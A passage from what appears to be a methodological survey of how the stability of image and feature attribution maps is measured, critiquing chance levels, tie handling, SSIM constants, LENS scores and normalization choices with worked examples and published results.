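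*The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) varied the weights of the criteria behind a university ranking. Only about five in a million of the sampled weightings reproduced the complete order, but the set of universities at the top barely changed.

### The chance level of top-k overlap

Two unrelated maps of d features have an expected overlap of k/d. If the second map ranks the features at random, each of the first map's top k features has probability k/d of landing in the second map's top k. The expected number of shared features is therefore k²/d, and dividing by k gives the expected overlap.

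The overlap expected by chance is about 13% for k = 100 of 784 pixels and about 2% for the top 1000 pixels of a 227 × 227 image. An overlap of 15% is therefore close to chance in the first setting and well above it in the second. For 100 of 784 pixels, the overlap between random pairs has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which compares the most important components inside language models, reports the exact probability that two random sets would overlap as much as the observed ones.

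Overlaps at different k are not comparable because the overlap expected by chance depends on k. It reaches 100% when k equals the number of features, so overlap must eventually rise with k even for random maps. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features, and the chance levels are those same percentages.

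Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a correction that makes different values of k easier to compare:

corrected overlap = (overlap − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

The corrected overlap is 0 on average for random sets and 1 for identical ones. In the running example, map c has a higher raw overlap for k = 3 (0.67) than for k = 2 (0.5), but the chance level is also higher (0.6 versus 0.4). The corrected overlap is 0.17 for both.

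The correction can change the conclusions drawn from published numbers. Wang and Kong, in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, attacked the integrated-gradients maps of ordinary image classifiers. They used k = 100 for handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures of the same size), and k = 1000 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

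| Dataset | Overlap after attack | Chance level | Corrected overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 0.322 | 0.128 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.428 | 0.128 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.467 | 0.326 | 0.21 |

CIFAR-10 has the highest raw overlap and the lowest corrected overlap. Its chance level assumes that the ranking covers all 3,072 colour values. The ranking cannot cover only the 1,024 pixels, because two sets of 1,000 out of 1,024 always share at least 976. The table shows that raw overlap is not enough to tell which classifier has the more stable maps. Corrected overlap is not enough either, because the attacks had different budgets.

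The value k/d is the correct chance level only if unrelated maps spread their top features evenly, and real maps often don't. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, measure how well attributions find the short stretches of DNA where particular proteins bind. For one protein, the chance level was 0.039 under uniform placement but 0.070 once they accounted for binding sites clustering near the middle of the sequence. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) reports that, for heart ultrasound, each type of network leaves its own grid-like structure in the maps, even in maps with no information about the input, so the chance level differs between networks.

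The effect can be large for stability scores. Suppose a handwritten digit covers 150 pixels and the attribution method gives every black pixel a score of zero. Two maps that rank the 150 digit pixels at random would share 67% of their top 100, about five times k/d. Comparing the maps of unrelated inputs gives a more realistic chance level than k/d.

### Ties and near-ties

The same digit shows how exact ties can affect rank correlation. Its 634 black pixels all have a score of zero, so the code needs a way to handle the ties. Corsi and Urbano describe two standard methods for Kendall correlation. The first, τₐ, is the average result of breaking the ties at random. The second, τ_b, corrects for the information that the ties remove, which in this example means leaving the tied pairs out of the calculation. Corsi and Urbano also warn against breaking ties by an arbitrary label such as an item's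 ID number, because the tied items then appear in the same order in both lists, which artificially raises the similarity.

If the scores of the 150 digit pixels in one map have nothing to do with those in the other, and the tester ranks by absolute score, the expected results are:

| Treatment of the black pixels | Kendall |
| --- | --- |
| Order them by position in the image | 0.96 |
| τ_b | 0.89 |
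| τₐ | 0.31 |
| Leave them out of the ranking | 0 |

Most of the apparent agreement comes from both maps assigning zero to the same background. Whether that should count depends on the question, but readers can learn very little from a reported Kendall correlation of 0.9 for such maps unless the paper explains how it treats ties.

Top-k overlap has the same weakness when ties fall at the cutoff. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared the ten highest-scored attention heads (components of a language model) in two versions of a model. The overlap was high when the code broke ties by a fixed rule and fell sharply when it broke them at random.

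Near-ties are harder to spot. Suppose a perturbation changes a map from (10, 5.01, 5.00, 4, 1) to (10, 5.00, 5.01, 4, 1). The l2 distance is only 0.014, but the top-2 overlap falls to 0.5. Two features can swap ranks only if at least one of their scores moves by at least half the gap between them. The smallest gap in map a is 1, so its order cannot change unless some score moves by at least 0.5.

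*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) turns this gap into ranking thickness, the probability that two features keep their order when the input changes slightly. This probability is hard to optimize, so the method uses the expected gap between the two scores instead. Protecting a top-k set only requires considering pairs with one feature inside the set and one outside. For k = 100 of 784 pixels, that is 68,400 of the 306,936 pairs.

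Conti and colleagues approach near-ties through their repeated runs on the same input, which give each feature a distribution of scores instead of a single score. For two features with distributions p and q, they define

separability = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If both are bell curves with standard deviation σ, a gap of σ between their means gives a separability of 0.55, a gap of 2σ gives 0.81 and a gap of 4σ gives 0.98. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair among the top k features has a separability above a chosen threshold.

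Suppose the scores of map a are averages over many runs, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.5. Features 2 and 3 are then two standard deviations apart, as are features 3 and 4. With a threshold of 0.8 the whole ranking passes and k is 5, but with a threshold of 0.9 it fails at the third feature and k is 2. The top-2 set can still change between runs, because k-stability requires the top k features to be separate only from each other, not from the next feature down. Here, feature 3 overtakes feature 2 in about 8% of runs.

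In their experiments with random forests, SHAP was at least as k-stable as LIME for 74% or more of the inputs on every dataset. The k-stability of DiCE, a third method, was often close to that of a baseline that assigns scores at random. In synthetic tests with importances between 0 and 0.4, k-stability fell as the number of features grew, because more scores had to fit into the same range. This makes k-stability as hard to compare across datasets as top-k overlap.

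A method that gives the same map on every run has perfect separability, even if two features' attribution scores differ by only 0.01 and a tiny change to the input could swap their ranks. A tester could check for this by calculating the same distributions from perturbed inputs instead of repeated runs.

### Kendall correlation and cosine similarity

Rank-based scores are awkward to optimize because they stay constant until two features swap ranks and then jump, so they have no useful gradient. In their top-k attack, Ghorbani and colleagues instead lower the combined relative score of the original top k pixels, which changes smoothly. Training models to produce more stable maps also requires a smooth substitute, and earlier defences mostly penalized the l1 distance between the original and perturbed maps.

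Wang and Kong argue for cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two maps. Their theorem concerns an original map Y and two perturbed maps X and X′. If X has the higher cosine similarity to Y, then its expected Kendall correlation with Y is at least as high as that of X′. This holds under several assumptions:

- All scores are non-negative, which Wang and Kong justify by noting that people usually take absolute values.
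- One can get from X to X′ by repeatedly swapping two scores or shrinking one, with the cosine similarity to Y never rising along the way.
- The original map Y is random, and the result is an average over the possible maps.

In the swapping part of the proof, swapping two scores in X lowers the cosine similarity only if those scores were in the same order as in Y, so the swap also puts a matching pair into the wrong order. The shrinking part seems to need one more assumption that the theorem leaves out: either of two features is equally likely to have the higher score in Y. For the second assumption, Wang and Kong found a suitable sequence in at least 80% of simulated cases with up to ten features, but an image has hundreds or thousands of features.

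The theorem is about averages, so its conclusion can fail for a particular map. The cosine similarity to map a is 1 for b, 0.984 for d and 0.978 for c, so c ranks last, as it does under Kendall correlation. But if feature 1 in map d were 6.1 instead of 7, d's cosine similarity would be 0.971, lower than c's, while its Kendall correlation would still be 1.

The argument against lp distances is simpler and doesn't use the theorem. Wang and Kong show three perturbed maps of one image, all at an l1 distance of 0.7 from the original, with very different Kendall correlations. The running example is more extreme, since map (b) has the largest l2 distance but keeps every rank, while map (c) has the smallest and does not. A defence that minimizes lp distance therefore also penalizes changes of scale, which don't affect the ranking. It can still work, because features can't swap ranks if the distance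 is small enough.

Their experiments support the cosine penalty less clearly than the theory suggests. The table gives the Kendall correlation after an attack for several ways of training the classifier. Adversarial training and TRADES are two standard methods for making predictions robust to attacks.

| Training | Handwritten digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.188 | 0.166 |
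| l1 penalty (IG-SUM-NORM) | 0.224 | 0.410 | 0.690 |
| Adversarial training | 0.185 | 0.152 | 0.558 |
| Adversarial training + cosine penalty | 0.158 | 0.375 | 0.578 |
| TRADES | 0.213 | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| TRADES + cosine penalty | 0.454 | 0.657 | 0.694 |

Adding the cosine penalty to TRADES gives the best result on every dataset, by a wide margin on the first two. Adding it to adversarial training gives lower scores than adding the l1 penalty on all three datasets, and on handwritten digits it makes the maps less stable than adversarial training alone. The choice of base method therefore matters at least as much as the choice of penalty. A fair comparison would also include TRADES with an l1 penalty, which Wang and Kong do not report.

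## Structural similarity and other scores that use pixel position

Top-k overlap and rank correlation don't use pixel position, so even a tiny shift of the map can lower them. The size of the drop depends on the shape of the highlights. Suppose the 100 highest-scored pixels form a solid 10 × 10 square. If a perturbation shifts the map one pixel to the right, the top-100 overlap is 0.9. If the 100 pixels instead form vertical lines one pixel wide with gaps between them, the same shift gives an overlap of 0, although a viewer would see practically the same heatmap. Gradient maps are often grainy, so they behave more like the lines than the square.

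### Structural similarity

Engineers designed structural similarity (SSIM) to judge how much compression damages a picture. The calculation places a small window, often 11 × 11 pixels, at the same position in both maps, compares the two patches inside it, moves the window along by one pixel and repeats. The final score is the average over all positions. For patches A and B,

SSIM(A, B) = (2μAμB + C₁) / (μA² + μB² + C₁) × (2σAB + C₂) / (σA² + σB² + C₂)

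Here μA and μB are the mean scores in the patches, σA² and σB² are their variances, and σAB is their covariance, which is positive when high scores in one patch coincide with high scores in the other.

The first factor compares the means, and is 1 if they are equal and about 0.8 if one is twice the other. The second factor compares contrast and pattern together. Two patches with the same pattern get about 0.8 if one has twice the contrast of the other, and unrelated patterns get about 0. SSIM ranges from −1 to 1, and only identical maps get 1.

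The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions from becoming unstable when the means or variances are close to zero. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) gives the usual choice as C₁ = (0.01 × L)² and C₂ = (0.03 × L)², where L is the range of possible pixel values. For L = 1, they are 0.0001 and 0.0009.

The running example has no spatial layout, but the formula can still be applied by treating its five features as one patch. With L = 10, map c scores 0.91, d 0.88 and b 0.85. Ranking the maps by l2 distance gives the same order, whereas rank correlation puts c last.

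SSIM only partly solves the problem of shifted maps, because the covariance still compares each pixel with the pixel at the same position. If the scores rise and fall across the image in waves 16 pixels long, a shift of one pixel reduces SSIM to about 0.92. If the waves are 4 pixels long, the same shift reduces it to about 0. A small shift therefore lowers SSIM much less when the highlights are broad and smooth than when they are fine-grained.

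### SSIM in studies of attribution maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used SSIM to test whether attribution maps of images (also called saliency maps) depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Low similarity is the good result in this test because it indicates that the maps depend on the learned weights.

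For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on which score was used. Spearman correlation of the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. SSIM and Spearman correlation of the absolute values still showed some similarity, and a viewer could still see the outline of the bird in the photograph.

*Hidden Monotonicity* repeated this kind of test with three scores. For plain gradient maps, Spearman correlation was 0.42, SSIM was 0.35 and the similarity of edge directions in the two maps was 0.19.

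In stability tests, a high SSIM indicates a stable explanation. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* added Gaussian noise to 100 photographs of tomato leaves and compared their attribution maps with those of the clean photographs. Average SSIM fell steadily as the noise increased, for both integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) used SSIM to measure the effect of attacks that make one image's attribution map resemble another's. On pet photographs and a VGG-16 network, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.43 and the paper's variant scored 0.87. The attacks targeted ordinary integrated gradients, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the variant would fare against an attack aimed at it.

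Researchers disagree about how high SSIM must be for two maps to count as similar. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared maps from separately trained chest X-ray models and used 0.5 as their lower baseline because it is the midpoint between 0 and 1. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) calls two maps similar only at 0.99 or above, based on how people perceive image quality. The highest score in the X-ray study, 0.836 for a method called XRAI, is well above the first threshold but far below the second. Neither threshold has a clear justification for attribution maps. SSIM can also be negative, so 0.5 is not the midpoint of its range.

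### The scale trap

A bigger problem is that the constants assume pixel values of a certain size, and attribution scores can be far smaller. Take two unrelated patches whose means are both zero. The first factor of SSIM is C₁/C₁ = 1. The covariance is zero on average, so the second factor is roughly

C₂ / (σA² + σB² + C₂)

The table gives the result for C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009 when both patches have the same standard deviation. The last column compares a patch with its exact negative, in which every supporting pixel becomes an opposing one.

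| Standard deviation | SSIM of unrelated patches | SSIM of opposite patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | −0.99 |

When attribution scores are tiny, every explanation looks stable, even if its scores are completely reversed. Tiny scores are normal. Integrated gradients, for example, divides the change in the model's output among all pixels, so if a probability rises from 0 to 1 for a 224 × 224 image, the average score is about 0.00002.

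Rescaling the maps helps but may not be enough. If a tester divides a map by its largest score, a few extreme pixels can leave most of the image with values near zero, and the windows there will still have an SSIM close to 1. This may partly explain why SSIM stayed high in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who scaled their maps to between −1 and 1. If randomizing the network scrambles the signs, most windows should have a covariance near zero, and their SSIM can then be high only where the variances are small compared with C₂.

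SSIM also depends on L. For maps between −1 and 1, L is 2 rather than 1, which makes both constants four times as large and raises the score of unrelated patches with a standard deviation of 0.03 from 0.33 to 0.67. *DSSIM* (2022), which applies SSIM to climate data, also found the results sensitive to the constants, especially the one in C₂. A paper that reports SSIM should therefore state the constants and the scale of the maps. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* defines SSIM without giving values for the constants. In one of its more stable examples, SSIM stays above 0.47 under the strongest noise, but unrelated patches can also reach 0.47 if their standard deviation is about 0.02 and L is 1.

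The expression for unrelated patches comes from *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to make a different point. When the maps' values are large enough to avoid the problem described above, random pixel noise gives an SSIM close to zero. A low score may therefore mean that the highlights have moved, or only that the method produces grainy maps. This favours noisy methods in the randomization test but penalizes them in a stability test.

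Arun and colleagues also used a better baseline than 0.5. For their randomization test, they averaged the SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps that the same method had produced for different images. This average is a chance level for the method. It also helps show when the scale of the scores inflates SSIM, since a method with tiny scores would get an SSIM near 1 even for unrelated images.

### The LENS scores

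Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, deal with shifts more directly. Their locality-sensitive (LENS) scores accept a match if it lies within w pixels. Let S be the set of the k highest-scored pixels in the original map and T the corresponding set in the perturbed map. Draw a square of side 2w + 1 around every pixel in a set, and write N(S) or N(T) for all the pixels that these squares cover. Then

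w-LENS precision = |S ∩ N(T)| / k

w-LENS recall = |T ∩ N(S)| / k

Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a perturbed top pixel within w pixels. Recall is the share of the perturbed top pixels that have an original top pixel within w pixels. In search engine evaluation, the two names are usually swapped. With w = 0, both scores equal the ordinary top-k overlap. With w = 1, the thin lines that scored 0 after a one-pixel shift score 1 on both.

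1-LENS precision and recall can differ a lot. Suppose the original top 100 pixels of a 28 × 28 image form a 10 × 10 square, and the perturbed map's top 100 form an even grid across the image. The 3 × 3 windows around the grid pixels cover the whole image, so precision is 1. Recall is only 0.16, because the windows around 84 of the 100 new pixels don't reach the square. Precision therefore rewards scattered top pixels in the perturbed map, so reporting it alone is risky.

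Kamath and colleagues compute Spearman or Kendall rank correlation after replacing each pixel's score with the average over its window. They prove that this smoothing never increases the l2 distance between two maps. Widening the windows also never lowers LENS precision or recall. So a higher score after either change is not evidence that the new score is more accurate.

They also propose a variant that spreads the selected pixels out, because an image may have several important parts and the ordinary top k pixels can all lie in one of them. The variant picks the highest-scored pixel, blocks the square around it, and repeats this with the remaining pixels until it has k. This doesn't always find the set with the highest total score among all sets spread out in this way, although Kamath and colleagues state that it does. In a row of pixels with scores 2, 3, 2, 0, 0, with w = 1 and k = 2, it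 picks the 3 and then a 0, while the two 2s would give a higher total.

### What LENS gives to unrelated maps

Wider windows also make accidental matches more likely. With k = 100 and w = 1, the windows can hold up to 900 pixels, and a handwritten-digit image has only 784. Kamath and colleagues do not report a chance level, but it is easy to approximate for top pixels that fall at random. A pixel fails to match only if none of the (2w + 1)² positions in its window contains a top pixel of the other map. For an image with d pixels, the expected LENS score is therefore about

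1 − (1 − k/d)^((2w + 1)²)

This is slightly too high, because the image border cuts off some of the windows. The table corrects for that, using the image sizes and values of k from the paper.

| Images | k | w | Most pixels the windows can cover | Chance level of top-k overlap | Chance level of LENS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (28 × 28) | 100 | 1 | all 784 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
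| Flower (128 × 128) | 1000 | 2 | all 16,384 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet (227 × 227) | 1000 | 3 | 49,000 of 51,529 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

Two random maps for handwritten digits get a LENS score close to 0.7, so a score of 0.7 does not by itself show that an explanation is stable. As with top-k overlap, unrelated maps score higher than this if both concentrate on the same part of the image. They can score well below it if their clusters are in different places, because the windows around clustered pixels overlap and cover less of the image.

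### The published LENS results

Kamath and colleagues applied the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues to integrated gradients. They stress that on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST the top-100 overlap is near 40%, while 1-LENS precision is above 90%. From this they conclude that the attack mostly moves the highlights locally. Their detailed results also include recall:

| Images | Top-100 overlap | 1-LENS precision | 1-LENS recall |
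| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Random placement | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

For Fashion-MNIST, both forms are well above the level for random placement, which supports their conclusion. The evidence for handwritten digits is weaker. Nearly all the original highlights still have a highlight beside them, but 38% of the highlights in the attacked map are in new places, and the recall is below the random level.

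The attack was also built to lower top-k overlap, so these figures are not a worst case for LENS. Kamath and colleagues tried to attack 1-LENS precision directly, but their attack was weaker than the original. They concluded that such attacks may need fundamentally different ideas. It is therefore still unknown how far a better attack could lower the score.

Their most striking example is an image from the Flower dataset, whose score rises from 0.14 to 0.95. Two changes produce this rise.

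| Score for the Flower image | Value | Random placement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-1000 overlap | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Top-1000 overlap, spread-out pixels | 0.22 | about 0.06 |
| 2-LENS recall | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 2-LENS recall, spread-out pixels | 0.95 | between 0.78 and about 0.95 |

Spreading the pixels out raises the score only to 0.22, and widening the windows raises it only to 0.40. Doing both raises it to 0.95, because the windows of spread-out pixels overlap less and cover more of the image. The random level in the last row depends on the size of the squares that the selection blocks off. If they are 5 × 5, like the windows, a rough calculation suggests that the windows of 1,000 randomly placed pixels cover about 95% of the image, so two unrelated maps would also score about 0.95.

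Averages over the whole dataset show the same pattern. Across three ways of training the model and three kinds of perturbation, the average top-1000 overlap ranges from 0.18 to 0.90, but the spread-out 2-LENS recall ranges only from 0.94 to 0.98. A score that varies so little across such different conditions is of little use for comparing methods. The spread-out variant does better with narrower windows. For the same Flower image, its 1-LENS recall is 0.87, while random placement would give roughly 0.5.

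LENS is more informative without the spread-out selection. On ImageNet, the average 3-LENS recall of integrated gradients is 0.85 after random noise and 0.28 after the top-k attack, so it separates harmless noise from a real attack even though top-1000 overlap is fairly low in both cases (0.31 and 0.05).

### The survey

To check whether LENS matches human judgement, Kamath and colleagues showed people a Flower image with two integrated-gradients maps, one from the original image and one from a perturbed copy, without saying which was which. Participants could answer that both maps explain the image well and are similar, that both explain it well but are dissimilar, that only map A or only map B explains it well, or that neither does. In the main result, 70.37% agreed with LENS and 29.63% with top-k overlap.

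These percentages depend heavily on how the answers were pooled. Only a preference for the original map counted as agreement with top-k overlap, while agreement with LENS included preferring the perturbed map and answering that the maps are dissimilar. Someone who chose at random among the first four answers would have agreed with LENS 75% of the time. The survey therefore shows that many people did not prefer the original map, but not that they found the two maps similar.

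An appendix lists three cases, and the headline figure matches the first:

| Perturbation | Top-1000 overlap | 3-LENS precision | Agreed with LENS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 0.34 | 0.93 | 70.37% |
| Attack | 0.08 | 0.52 | 81.48% |
| Random noise | 0.36 | 0.80 | 93.55% |

Agreement was lowest in the case with the highest LENS score, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that LENS tracks what people see. The sample was probably also small, since 70.37% is 19 out of 27 and 81.48% is 22 out of 27. With 27 answers, the uncertainty around the headline figure of 70.37% would run from about 50% to 85%. The result for random noise is the most convincing of the three, but a better survey would ask people how similar the two maps look.

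### Centre of mass and transport distances

Other scores measure how many pixels the importance has moved. The centre of mass of a map is the average pixel position, weighted by the attribution scores. The stability score is the distance between the centres of the two maps. If a map shifts by one pixel, so does its centre. Ghorbani and colleagues designed one of their attacks to move this centre as far as possible. This score can miss changes because opposite movements cancel. If half of a highlight moves 10 pixels to the left and the other half 10 pixels to the right, the centre stays where it was.

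A transport distance avoids this. The tester scales both maps to a total of 1, treats the scores as piles of sand, and finds the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. The transport distance is 1 for the one-pixel shift and 10 for the split highlight. An exact calculation has to consider every pair of pixels, about 600,000 pairs for a handwritten digit but 2.7 billion for a 227 × 227 image. Because an amount of sand can't be negative, the tester also has to take absolute values or compare the positive and negative scores separately.

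## Normalizing the attribution map before comparing

A transport distance requires two maps with the same total, so the tester has to rescale them first. An l2 distance can be computed without rescaling, but it depends on the units of the attribution scores, which differ between attribution methods. Most testers therefore normalize (rescale) the maps before comparing them. They can do this in several ways, and the choice can determine which map looks least stable.

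### Scores in different units

Gradient scores measure the change in the output per unit of input, while integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values are in units of the output. *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) prints the sum of the raw scores under each integrated-gradients heatmap. This sum approximates the difference between the model's score for the image and its score for a black image.

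Suppose a model computes the area of a square in cm² from its side length, and the side grows from 10 cm to 10.1 cm.

| Unit of the side | Change in the gradient | Change in integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centimetres | 0.2 | 2.01 |
| Metres | 20 | 2.01 |

The gradient looks ten times as stable as integrated gradients when the input is measured in centimetres, but only a tenth as stable when it is measured in metres. Relative to the original scores, the gradient changes by 1% and integrated gradients by 2% in either unit.

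Methods can also differ in the signs of their scores. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares gradient methods, whose scores can be negative, with CAM methods, which highlight regions of an image with only positive scores. It takes absolute values, then applies min-max scaling, which moves the lowest score in each map to 0 and the highest to 1. Yeh and colleagues scale each map to unit length and compare only scores that have the same units. They compare plain gradients with other scores per unit of input, and gradient times input with other scores in units of the output.

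### The running example, rescaled

The tester gives a map unit l2 length by dividing every score by √(φ₁² + … + φ_d²). Maps a and c have length 13.34, map b has length 20.01 and map d has length 11.27. The table shows the l2 distance from map a after different kinds of scaling.

| Scaling | b (every score times 1.5) | c (scores of features 2 and 4 swapped) | d (score of feature 1 lowered) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
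| None | 6.67 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| Each map to unit l2 length | 0 | 0.212 | 0.177 |
| Each map by its largest absolute value | 0 | 0.283 | 0.379 |
| Both maps by the length of the original | 0.500 | 0.212 | 0.225 |

Without scaling, c is the most stable, followed by d and then b. Scaling the maps to unit length reverses this order. The distance between two unit-length maps is √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity), so it depends only on the angle between them. Map b points in the same direction as a, so its distance from a becomes zero.

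Scaling by the largest absolute value makes d the least stable. Only the largest score in d changes, falling from 10 to 7. After scaling, feature 1 has a score of 1 in both maps, while every other feature's score appears to have risen by 43%. This scaling can therefore make a change in one pixel's score look like a change across the whole image.

Dividing all three distances by the same number, the original map's length, keeps their raw order. It also removes the units, which allows comparisons between methods.

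Min-max scaling usually behaves like division by the largest value, because the lowest absolute score in an image is normally close to zero. But it can exaggerate differences when the scores are nearly equal. If a map changes from (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) to (1.02, 1.01, 1.00), min-max scaling gives (0, 0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0), which are 1.41 apart. If the original maps are scaled to unit length instead, they are 0.016 apart.

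### Dense and sparse maps

Scaling by the largest value has another problem when methods spread importance over different numbers of features. Suppose one method gives all 784 pixels of a digit image the same score, and another gives equal scores to 4 pixels and zero to the rest. A perturbation raises half of each map's nonzero scores by 10% and lowers the other half by 10%. Both maps have changed equally relative to their own scores.

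Dividing each map by its largest value sets all the original nonzero scores to 1. In the perturbed map, the raised scores also become 1 and the lowered ones become 0.9/1.1 = 0.818. Half of the nonzero scores therefore differ by 0.182, and the l2 distance is 0.182 × √392 = 3.6 for the dense map but 0.182 × √2 = 0.26 for the sparse one.

| Scaling | Distance | 784 equal scores | 4 equal scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
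| Largest absolute value | l2 | 3.6 | 0.26 |
| Sum of absolute values | l2 | 0.0036 | 0.05 |
| l2 length | l2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sum of absolute values | l1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Largest absolute value | l-infinity | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The dense map looks 14 times less stable with the first combination and 14 times more stable with the second. The bias disappears in this example when the same norm is used to scale the maps and to measure the distance between them. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also avoids the bias, but it does so by scaling by the largest value and then dividing the l2 distance by the length of the scaled original map, which gives 0.13 for both maps.

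Some scores, such as attention weights, are already scaled. Attention weights control how much a transformer network draws on each part of its input, and they are usually positive and add up to 1. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) show that the largest possible l2 change in these weights shrinks as the network is forced to spread them more evenly, and they treat this as a limit on robustness. Part of the effect may come from the size of the maps, because 784 equal weights have an l2 length of only 0.036, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1.

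### When the size of the scores matters

Scaling to unit length makes sense if the size of the map carries no useful information. For example, logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability p, and its gradient map is p(1 − p) times the weights. When p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the gradient scores all shrink by a factor of about 10 but their proportions stay the same, so the two maps are identical after scaling.

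Dividing by the original map's length gives a change of 0.90 for this pair of inputs, but 8.9 if the tester starts from the input with p = 0.999 and perturbs it towards the other. The score depends on which input counts as the original, and it has no upper limit.

Other readers care about the size of the scores. If the scores are percentage points of default risk in a loan application, map b raises the contribution of feature 2 from 6 points to 9, and an applicant would probably want to know that. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values limit this kind of change because their scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. The scores add up to 26 in map a and 39 in map b, so these methods could produce both maps only if that difference grew by half.

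Such a change is plausible if the output is a logit, the unbounded number that a classifier converts into a probability. When the probability rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, the logit rises from 6.9 to 9.2. If the baseline logit is zero, the sum of the integrated-gradients scores then increases by a third, although the probability has barely changed.

A tester can report both parts of a change. Let s be the perturbed map's length divided by the original's, and u the distance between the two maps at unit length. Then

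(distance ÷ original length)² = (s − 1)² + s × u²

The first term measures the change in length and the second the change in direction. For map d, s is 0.845 and u is 0.177, so the terms are 0.024 and 0.026, and almost half of the squared change comes from the change in length. The change is entirely in length for map b and entirely in direction for map c.

Scaling maps to unit length can also exaggerate changes that hardly matter. After scaling, the distance between (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) is 1.41, the same as between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the model's output is a probability, attributions of 0.001 may be negligible. The problem is even worse for relative-change metrics that divide each feature's change by that feature's own score.

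### Absolute values

Taking absolute values never increases the l1, l2 or l-infinity distance between two attribution maps, because |φᵢ| and |φ′ᵢ| are never further apart than φᵢ and φ′ᵢ. This still holds after scaling each map to unit length or by its largest absolute value, since neither divisor depends on the signs. Removing the signs can therefore make a method look more stable by these distances, but never less stable.

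Taking absolute values also lowers the distance expected by chance. Two unrelated unit-length maps with many features are typically about 1.41 apart if positive and negative scores are equally common. If the scores also follow a normal distribution, the typical distance after taking absolute values is 0.85. A distance of 0.8 is therefore well below chance for signed maps but close to it for unsigned ones.

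Yeh and colleagues measured how attribution signs affect the results of a version of Adebayo and colleagues' model-randomization test. They replaced the last layer of a trained image classifier with random weights and calculated the rank correlation between the attribution maps before and after. Their own method, "Square", minimizes infidelity when square patches are removed from the image.

| Method | Correlation of signed maps | Correlation of absolute values |
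| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Square | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Taking absolute values more than triples the correlation for the gradient and for integrated gradients, probably because the earlier layers still respond to the same edges and textures, while the random last layer changes whether they count for or against the class. SmoothGrad lowers the gradient's correlation for signed maps but raises it for unsigned ones, although these differences are small and Yeh and colleagues give no error margins.

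Low similarity is the good result in the randomization test, so a paper that uses signed maps there and unsigned maps for stability would make its method look better than it is on both tests. The safest choice is to keep the signs if users will see them, for example as red and blue pixels.

### Colour channels

A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so most methods produce three scores per pixel. The tester has to combine them to draw a single heatmap. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) uses the average. The *Saliency Maps* page in the documentation of Xplique, another explanation library, describes taking the maximum for the gradient method.

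The choice matters when the channels have opposite signs. Suppose a pixel's scores change from (3, −3, 0.1) to (3.2, −2.9, 0.1).

| Combination | Before | After | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.1 | 0.4 | 300% |
| Sum of absolute values | 6.1 | 6.2 | 2% |
| Largest absolute value | 3.0 | 3.2 | 7% |

Averaging the channels gives the same relative change as summing them. All of these combinations can also miss a large change. If the three channel scores go from (3, −3, 0) to (−3, 3, 0), every combined score stays the same, although the Euclidean distance between the two sets of scores is about 8.5.

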